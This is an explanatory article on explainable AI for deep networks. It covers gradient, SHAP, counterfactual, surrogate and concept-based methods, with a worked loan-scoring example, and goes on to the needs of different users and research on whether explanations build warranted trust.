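# Explaining deep networks to the people who use them: needs, values, concerns and practical limits

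## What it means to explain a deep network

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model behaves as it does. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) traces work on explaining neural networks back to the late 1980s. Most of the best-known methods appeared between 2016 and 2018, when deep networks were spreading into medical imaging, driving and other work where a mistake can hurt someone.

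A deep network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic part is the unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. The units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

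### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight, but doing so does not help them understand its predictions. A person can follow some simpler models directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints one in full, a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. A 40-year-old with five prior offences is predicted to be arrested only because of the third rule. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. A small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions,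 is just as easy to read because the reader simply follows the branches that apply.

A network has no such path. Nearly every weight affects every output, by an amount that depends on the activity of the other units. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a very small network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights. Networks with millions of weights are common, and large language models have billions.

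An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained network, and often one input, and returns something meant to show a person why the network behaves as it does. What it returns is smaller than the network's full formula. If the procedure runs after training, on a model not designed to be readable, the result is called a post-hoc explanation.

An explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole model. A customer wants to know why the bank refused this loan, while the bank's risk staff may want to know how the model treats applicants in general. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. As *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out, a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may have played no part in a particular refusal, and a feature that mattered in one refusal may matter little overall. Local explanations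 are easier to get right because they only have to hold near one input, but they may imply very little about any other input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the gradient, the slope of the output at one point. If we know only that a function has a slope everywhere, learning the slope at one input rules out no pattern of predictions on any finite sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

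### The main kinds

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (gradient, SHAP) | The network, one input and often a baseline, meaning a reference input to compare with | A number for each input feature |
| Counterfactual | The network, one input, the desired outcome and a measure of distance | A changed input that gets the desired outcome |
| Surrogate or rule (LIME, anchors) | The network's outputs on many inputs, often altered copies of one input | A small readable model, or an if-then rule, that imitates the network |
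| Concept-based (TCAV) | The network's internal values, a set of examples of a concept, and an output class | A score for the concept's effect on that class |
| A language model's own account | A question to the model | A text |

A network with a single unit is enough to show how far apart the answers can lie. It scores loan applications by

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ is income and x₂ is repayment record, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank approves a loan if f is at least 0.2. An applicant comes in at (0.3, 0.5). The sum inside the brackets is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.2, the maximum turns it into 0, and the bank refuses. This network is small enough to read directly, so one can check each explanation against what really goes on inside it.

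### The gradient

The gradient lists how steeply the output rises with each input at the point in question:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂)

Around (0.3, 0.5) the function is flat. Raising income to 0.31 gives a sum of −0.19, so the score stays at 0, and an equally small increase in the repayment record doesn't change the score either. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), which correctly shows that a very small change in either feature would not move the score. The refusal still depended on income and repayment record, because the network has no other inputs, so it would be a serious mistake to read the two zeros as meaning that these features had nothing to do with it.

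Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable function to show that a gradient can miss the cause of an output. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x alone determines the output. They conclude that an attribution needs a baseline, because people also assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

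For an image, the gradient gives one number per pixel, which software usually displays as a heatmap, or saliency map. A heatmap shows which pixels the network's output is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them. Rudin prints two heatmaps for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players are the input features. One starts from the baseline and switches the features over to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. Since the size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

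φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S are known, which Lundberg and Lee define as the model's expected output given those features. The loan example uses a simpler version that fills in the missing features from one fixed baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley.

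Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work through this version for refused loans. The authors, from the bank Wells Fargo, report that lenders commonly set the reference point at or near the highest values of the features, which here means (1, 1). With two features the calculation needs four scores:

- f(1, 1) = 1, the baseline
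- f(0.3, 1) = 0.3, with only income switched
- f(1, 0.5) = 0.5, with only the repayment record switched
- f(0.3, 0.5) = 0, the applicant

If income switches first, the score moves from 1 to 0.3, a change of −0.7. If it switches second, the score moves from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The average is −0.6. For the repayment record, the two changes are −0.5 and −0.3, and the average is −0.4. The two averages add up to −1, the applicant's score minus the baseline's. Without the cut-off at zero, the model would be linear, so the order would make no difference and the shares would be −0.7 and −0.5. The cut-off makes the total fall 0.2 smaller, and SHAP splits that difference equally between the two features.

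So in the pair (−0.6, −0.4), the first number is the part of the gap between this applicant and a perfect one that goes with income, and the second is the part that goes with the repayment record. The calculation doesn't use the approval threshold, so the numbers would be the same whether the bank approved at 0.1 or at 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that no other additive attribution satisfies three reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution rises. This result assumes a fixed v and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, leaves the choice of v open. The shares add up whatever the baseline, but a different baseline would give this applicant different shares. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out to lenders that an exact sum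 accounts for the chosen comparison but does not show that it was the right one.

### The nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the decision would have been different. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who earns £30,000, does not get a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The nearest one solves

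minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ that get the other decision

where d is a measure of distance. To find it for a network, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty and minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score to reach, raising λ until the result comes close enough to y′. They start the search from several random points. The loan example shows one reason why that is wise: at the applicant's own point the slope is zero, and a search that follows slopes would never leave it.

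Finding the nearest counterfactual here doesn't require a search. Approval requires x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.2, so the two features must sum to at least 1.2. The applicant's features sum to 0.8, which is 0.4 short. Measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change that would have led the bank to say yes is to add 0.2 to each feature. This gives the nearest counterfactual, (0.5, 0.7), which is about 0.28 away and scores exactly 0.2.

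Which change counts as least depends on how distance is measured. Minimizing straight-line distance spreads the change over many features. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up the absolute changes, after dividing each by how much the feature typically varies, because this tends to alter few features. Without the division, raising the applicant's income alone to 0.7 counts as a change of 0.4, the same as raising the repayment record alone to 0.9 or any mixture of the two. Günther and colleagues add that, in practice, search programs often return an input that flips the decision with no guarantee that it is the nearest.

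### Surrogates and rules

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best-known local surrogate is LIME, from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the network's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the network f near the input x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The result is a short list of features with weights.

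Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this. In the loan example, LIME's weights depend on how widely it samples. If it samples only within about 0.14 of the applicant, every score is 0, so both weights are 0. A wider sample includes points on the slope, and both weights become positive.

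Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) are if-then rules that are locally sufficient for a prediction. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. One anchor for the refused applicant is "income below 0.6 and repayment record below 0.6". Two such scores can't reach the total of 1.2 needed for approval, so the rule's precision is 100%. If applicants are spread evenly over both scales, its coverage is 36%. Under the same assumption, the looser rule "income below 0.5" covers half of all applicants, 91% of whom are refused. An anchor suits the question "what about this application was enough for a refusal?"

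Surrogates can also be global. For example, researchers can train a decision tree on the network's outputs over a large set of inputs, then read the tree.

### Concepts, and the model's own words

Pixels are poorly suited to explaining a network's output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, observes that when a network labels a photograph "doctor", people really want to know whether a concept such as "woman" mattered to the label. TCAV, the method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), is designed to answer such questions, even about concepts that played no part in training. The user supplies one set of pictures that show the concept and another set that do not. The method runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and finds the direction in that layer's values that separates them. It then measures how much the "doctor" score rises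 when the layer's values move slightly in that direction, and averages this over all the pictures that the network labels "doctor". In the version that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes, a statistical test then compares the result with those from random pictures. The result applies to a class of outputs, so it falls between a local and a global explanation.

Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a layer's values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers find the features first and then work out what concept each one stands for. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 31% as work on concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% as work on attribution and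 saliency maps.

A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, either before or after giving it. This text is easy to read, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Faithful, plausible, or readable from the start

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes, and it is hard to test. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. They think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a plausible but unfaithful reason for it.

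For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the problem by having people build models that are readable by design, such as the three-rule list. A post-hoc explanation that matched a deep network everywhere would duplicate it and make the network unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even a simpler explanation that predicts the outputs well can misdescribe the computation. For example, if a model uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could imitate it closely but would name a feature the model doesn't use. Rudin holds that readable models with well-chosen, meaningful features usually lose little or no accuracy.

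The argument for readable models is strong in credit and criminal justice, where the data come as tables of features, and the comparison with COMPAS supports it. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any claim to be readable by design needs checking. Some researchers, for example, treated attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to weight the words of its input, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this. The argument is weaker where nobody knows how to build a readable model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer readable models where feasible, but they grant that large language models and many other modern systems have no known readable version, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

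## Who uses explanations and what each user needs

A refused loan applicant, the clerk who tells them and the engineer who trained the network want an explanation for different reasons. Ras and colleagues divide the people involved with a deep network into six kinds of user. Two are experts, who build or modify the network, and four are lay users, who don't need to know how it works inside. A cardiologist who uses a network is therefore a lay user, despite their medical expertise. The running example is a self-driving car.

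| User | In the self-driving car example | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (expert) | Designs the network that finds and labels objects in video | How design choices affect performance, and where errors come from |
| Developer (expert) | Builds the planning system that uses the network's output to decide what the car does | How the network behaves in the situations the product will meet |
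| Owner (lay) | Acquires the planning system and produces a car with it | What the product can do, and how far a malfunction is due to the network |
| End user (lay) | Buys the car and travels in it | Why the car did what it did, and why it doesn't do what the advertising promised |
| Data subject (lay) | Walks, lives or drives along the route, where the car's cameras record them | Whether the consequences are ethically acceptable |
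| Outside stakeholder (lay) | Writes the traffic laws or insures the car | Whether the product raises legal or ethical problems at any stage |

One person can be several of these at once. Someone who buys software for personal use is both its owner and its end user.

Ras and colleagues expect experts and lay users to ask for different things. Engineers and developers want to know whether the network works as intended, so that they can repair it. Lay users normally receive a product with some guarantee that it works, and they ask for a local explanation when a particular outcome looks wrong to them. Doctors don't fit this pattern well, because *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) describes two studies in which medical practitioners also wanted global facts about a tool, such as what its training data contained and how recent the model was.

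### From a value to a question

The same paper traces each request for an explanation back to a value, either ethical, such as fairness or privacy, or functional, such as accuracy or speed. People's values lead to concerns about a particular technology, and in a particular application each concern becomes a question they can ask the system. For example, someone who values fairness worries about discrimination and asks whether race influenced the outcome, and someone who values accuracy asks how reliable the data were.

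Ras and colleagues list five general concerns:

- Flawed data collection: the people who labelled the training examples may have had prejudices, and data from one setting may not suit another. Video from one city may prepare a car badly for the roads of a different one.
- Inscrutable data use: people often don't know which of their data a system uses, or for what. Critics raised this about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud.
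- Suboptimal inferences: networks learn correlations, so an output may rest on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause.
- Undesirable outcomes: a result may conflict with what the person affected values, such as privacy.
- Adversarial attacks: an attacker can alter an image or a recording too slightly for anyone to notice and still make the network misclassify it.

Explanation methods can help answer only some of the resulting questions, because these methods analyse a network that has already been trained. SHAP can help show whether a feature influenced an output, but no attribution will show who labelled the photographs or whether the cameras ever filmed snow.

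Ras and colleagues say that explanations cannot settle concerns about biased datasets or suspicions of unfair outcomes. Pictures of what a network has learned may help someone spot bias in a dataset, but addressing suspected unfairness requires laws and regulation.

They also list four properties that a good explanation method should have. Fidelity is agreement with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a surrogate can match the outputs without using the same features. Interpretability combines clarity, meaning the explanation allows only one reading, and parsimony, meaning it is simple. Generalizability is the range of networks the method works on, and explanatory power is the number of kinds of question it can answer.

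These properties matter more to some users than to others. Generalizability helps an engineer who works with many networks, but a loan applicant faces only one. The anchor "income below 0.6 and repayment record below 0.6" is clear and parsimonious, but a refused applicant can't learn from it what to change. If the applicant's income rose to 0.6 and their repayment record stayed at 0.5, the rule would no longer apply, but the bank would still refuse the loan.

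### Methods for lay users

In 2018, Ras and colleagues concluded that existing explanation methods served experts and that, as far as they knew, none existed for lay users. Their ideal was an interface that could answer questions about every operation of an application in simple language. Their conclusion was a little harsh even then, because Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations a year earlier. People can follow "an income of £45,000 would have been enough" without understanding networks, though it tells them only what would have changed the decision.

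Lay users now have far more explanation tools available to them. *Imaginative Thought*, a review, reports several hundred algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe an IBM demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist.

Researchers often do not test explanations on the people meant to read them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals. Builders and users also disagree about what is worth explaining. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians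 wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

### Sorting people by role, knowledge or question

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) also uses six roles but defines them differently. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, data-subjects are those whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

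Ras and her co-authors put the people affected by a decision and the people whose data a system processes into one category, but it can help to separate them. When a network scores loan applications, a refused applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score. A past borrower whose records helped train the network may want to know whether deleting those records would change anything, and an attribution for the applicant's refusal doesn't answer that. Deletion has no effect on a neural network until someone retrains it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar stored cases, changes at once.

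Roles are harder to assign in medicine. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor is the doctor, who acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who ultimately decides whether to have it. In a bail hearing, the judge is the executor and the defendant is the decision-subject. If the defendant's lawyers appeal, they become examiners. People in different roles may also want opposite things. The more clearly a lender explains its risk score, the more it may fear that applicants will game it.

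Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide users into model builders, breakers and consumers. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that such categories don't separate what people know from what they need. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnosis, but they have very different medical knowledge. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. Almost everyone, whatever their role, wants to know whether a model is biased.

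Suresh and colleagues' alternative describes users' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject the data are about, or the wider social setting. A defendant might know nothing about machine learning or case law but a great deal about how police patrol the streets where the arrest data come from. The scheme divides needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers and found that it could describe the users and needs in them consistently.

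*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) organizes users' needs by the questions they ask, such as how the system works overall, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, and what would happen if an input changed. This makes it easier to choose an explanation method. An attribution addresses "why this result?", a counterfactual "how could I get the other one?" and an anchor "what would keep the result the same?"

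According to Hoffman and colleagues, Langer and colleagues (2021) list 28 requirements that people hope explanations will help meet, including fairness, confidence and performance, and match them to users, developers, regulators and affected parties. Hoffman's team considers many such matchings speculative. They interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems. All but two had worked in more than one role, and people in the same stakeholder group had different responsibilities and needed different explanations. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to someone else. The sample was small and highly educated, with 16 men and two women, so the findings are weak evidence about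 the general public.

### Two cardiologists and one patient

The interviews by Haas and colleagues test more closely whether people in one role need the same thing. They showed three explanations of one prediction to 15 German healthcare professionals, twelve of them cardiologists. A model had estimated a patient's risk of decompensation, an acute worsening of heart failure, from seven laboratory values. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but all three explanation methods also work on deep networks. The participants saw SHAP values as a bar chart, counterfactuals as a table of three what-if cases, and an anchor as a written rule with two laboratory values.

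Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, two chose the anchor and one chose the counterfactuals. Ten put the anchor last. One cardiologist with 30 years' experience liked the anchor because it was short and immediately clear. Another cardiologist, with 25 years' experience, complained that it reduced the patient to two laboratory values and wanted to understand how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Neither had used AI at work. Their role, medical experience and experience with AI would not have predicted this disagreement.

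One person's needs can also change from case to case. A doctor in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation if the predicted risk conflicted with their own impression of the patient, but probably not if the two agreed. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians linked the need for explanation to the complexity of the case. One of them, a nurse, saw less need for an explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia. Two clinicians mentioned experience, and one thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Designers can use roles to decide whom to ask, but they still have to ask those people what they need.

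### Why this and not that

Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should build on what philosophy and psychology have found about how people explain things to each other. One of his main claims is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil.

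The loan network shows how much the foil matters. The applicant at (0.3, 0.5) might ask, "Why was I refused when my neighbour got a loan?" If the neighbour is at (0.8, 0.5), the answer is income, because their repayment records are the same. If the neighbour is at (0.3, 0.95), the answer is the repayment record. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal. In SHAP, the baseline serves as the foil. With the first neighbour as the baseline, SHAP attributes the whole difference of −0.3 to income and none of it to the repayment record. An explanation can therefore be accurate and still not answer the applicant's question, if its baseline isn't the comparison they had in mind.

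Miller also claims that people select one or two causes, often the unusual ones, and don't expect a complete list. Someone asking why a house burned down wants to hear about the faulty heater, not the oxygen in the air.

The cardiologists' reactions support this only in part. Ten of the 15 participants in Haas and colleagues' study found the two-value rule too simple or uninformative. One said that it only repeated what they already knew, which fits Miller's view, since a good selection depends on what the listener doesn't know. Another said that experienced cardiologists prefer to see a broader set of data, which fits Miller's view less well. The contrastive format also had problems. Six participants at first misread the three what-if cases as measurements taken over time. Others pointed out that doctors can't directly change some of the values, and that a patient couldn't survive one of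 the suggested sodium levels.

### Comparing doctors and patients

A study from November 2026 used a clinical scenario to compare physicians with patient proxies, who stand in for patients. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued causal explanations, which name the cause of a result, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process behind it. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Proxies are an imperfect substitute because someone imagining an illness may not want to know the same things as someone who has it.

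The bachelor's thesis *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024) found a sharper split in a case about a brain tumour. Patients preferred long mechanistic explanations, while doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall. Both studies suggest that one text won't serve doctors and patients equally well, but their findings differ too much to specify what each group should get.

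Preferences about format vary too. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people how a system that analyses patients' reviews should explain itself. Forty-five per cent wanted text combined with visuals or keywords, 27% wanted text alone and only 8% wanted graphs alone. The cardiologists, by contrast, mostly liked the bar chart. But 95% of the 60 respondents had a university degree and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what patients in general want. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, users were about equally satisfied with interactive, visual, textual and quantitative explanations.

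Surveys may also exaggerate how much people want explanations. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe a "why-not mentality", in which people offered an explanation tend to accept because they see no downside. Open questions may understate the need, since people must imagine what they might have wanted. The team therefore asked 66 people what had confused them in software they had recently used and what they did next. From the answers they compiled a list of signs that a user needs an explanation, such as entering the wrong password several times, that a program could detect.

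In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The why-not mentality is a reason to treat this finding with caution. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses, so liking explanations does not protect doctors from trusting a wrong diagnosis.

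## Trust, and when it is warranted

Researchers and companies often justify explanation methods by saying they build trust. But a doctor can trust a system's diagnosis even when it is wrong, so it matters what kind of trust the explanations build and whether the system deserves it.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system that could fail. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do what people depend on it to do. Satisfaction with an explanation is an opinion of the explanation itself, such as that it is clear and detailed enough. A loan officer may be very satisfied with a SHAP chart and conclude from it that the network is unreliable. Another may distrust the network but follow its scores because the bank insists on it.

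*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions. First, the person must see a risk. A loan officer, for example, has to know that a score could be wrong and that a default would be costly. Second, the person must trust the network to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract. The officer depends on the network to predict defaults, while an applicant depends on it not to refuse a loan they could repay. An overcautious network might satisfy the officer but refuse many applicants who could repay, so asking whether people "trust the network" is too vague.

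Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust AI, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or commitment. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) summarises this view and replies that people do treat AI as something they can trust, rightly or wrongly. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

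### Warranted trust

Trust is warranted when the system is dependable for the use in question. Jacovi and colleagues also require that this dependability cause the trust. In their example, someone trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but this person would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse. By the stricter definition, the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

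The stricter definition leads to a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model is, and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. To test an explanation method, they could show people SHAP charts from an accurate loan network and from a deliberately damaged one. If people trusted both networks equally, the charts would not be helping them judge either. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust.

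### Trust without understanding

The argument that explanations are valuable because they build trust has four steps:

1. People distrust what they cannot understand.
2. Explanations give them understanding.
3. Understanding leads them to trust the system.
4. More trust is good.

In medicine, people often trust what they cannot understand. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. Opponents of requiring explainability point out that doctors regularly prescribe acetaminophen (paracetamol) and metformin, a diabetes drug, although nobody fully knows how they work. One opponent, London, argues that rigorous testing is often more reliable than a theory of why a treatment works, and that choosing a less accurate model can cause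 avoidable illness and death. Patients also trust doctors whose reasoning they could not follow.

Supporters of explainability reply that a drug trial is a better guide to the next patient than a model's test results are, because a drug usually works in the next hospital too and a model may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Supporters add that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient they weighed, and can withhold the drug from someone very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, which requires good documentation rather than an explanation of each output.

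People can reasonably trust something they do not understand, as they do with medicines, if someone has tested it under the conditions in which they will use it. The Thai hospital shows how easily a network can be used in conditions it was not tested in. A heatmap would not have fixed the poor lighting there, but a trial in that hospital would have exposed the problem.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust extrinsic when it is based on testing or past performance, and intrinsic when it is based on the reasoning. For example, people may trust one doctor for a long record of correct diagnoses and another for citing respectable studies. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed clinical psychologists in Denmark, who wanted both kinds of evidence. The psychologists found it helpful to see how uncertain the model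 was and which answers counted for and against its prediction. They would still trust it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance.

### When understanding lowers trust

An explanation gives someone understanding only if it is faithful and they can follow it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that intrinsic trust also requires the model's reasoning to match the person's idea of good reasoning. A layperson who does not know what good reasoning about a tumour looks like cannot gain this kind of trust, even from a small decision tree.

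If a model's reasoning is bad, understanding it should make people trust the model less. Anyone who sees from LIME's output that the atheism classifier relied on words such as "Posting" has good reason to distrust the classifier. Jacovi and colleagues consider helping people distrust an untrustworthy system a proper aim of explanation.

The form of an explanation can also affect people's reliance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each changed feature, with counterfactuals that give intervals. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

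### What 90 studies found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). If the two quantities follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and we pick two people at random, the person with the more explainable system will report more trust about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

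Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak on the scale they use, where weak means anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

The narrow confidence interval is for the average correlation, and individual studies vary much more. About 78% of the variation in their results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability and trust are therefore almost unrelated in some settings and about twice as strongly related as average in others.

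A correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may also find it easier to understand. Sometimes trust comes mainly from something other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation barely affected their trust, which came mostly from knowing that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool.

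There are few studies of clinicians, and their results conflict. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. In a larger study of 223 physicians, marks on X-rays showing the reason for the advice they received made no meaningful difference to their confidence in their own diagnoses.

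### Why more trust is not always better

People will misuse a bad system if they trust it too much and leave a good one unused if they distrust it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) therefore argues that the goal should be calibrated trust, where people trust a system as much as it deserves. Everett and colleagues also warn researchers not to assume that more trust is better.

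An explanation can raise trust without calibrating it. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, of 41 medical practitioners working with chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

Loi and a co-author define trust in a system as depending on it without constantly checking it. On this view, an explanation can support trust if it gives people good reason to check less, for example when experts have studied the network's reasoning before a hospital adopts it. But a doctor who has to study the explanation of every output is still monitoring the system.

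### Questionnaires and behaviour

Sixty of the 90 studies Atf and Lewis reviewed measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which can be a poor guide to what people do. Suppose a network advises two loan officers on the same 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. Officer A rates their trust at 7 out of 7, follows every recommendation and gets 80 decisions right. Officer B rates their trust at 4 out of 7, follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations, rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones and gets 85 decisions right. Judged by a questionnaire, A would look like the greater success, but B relies on the network more appropriately.

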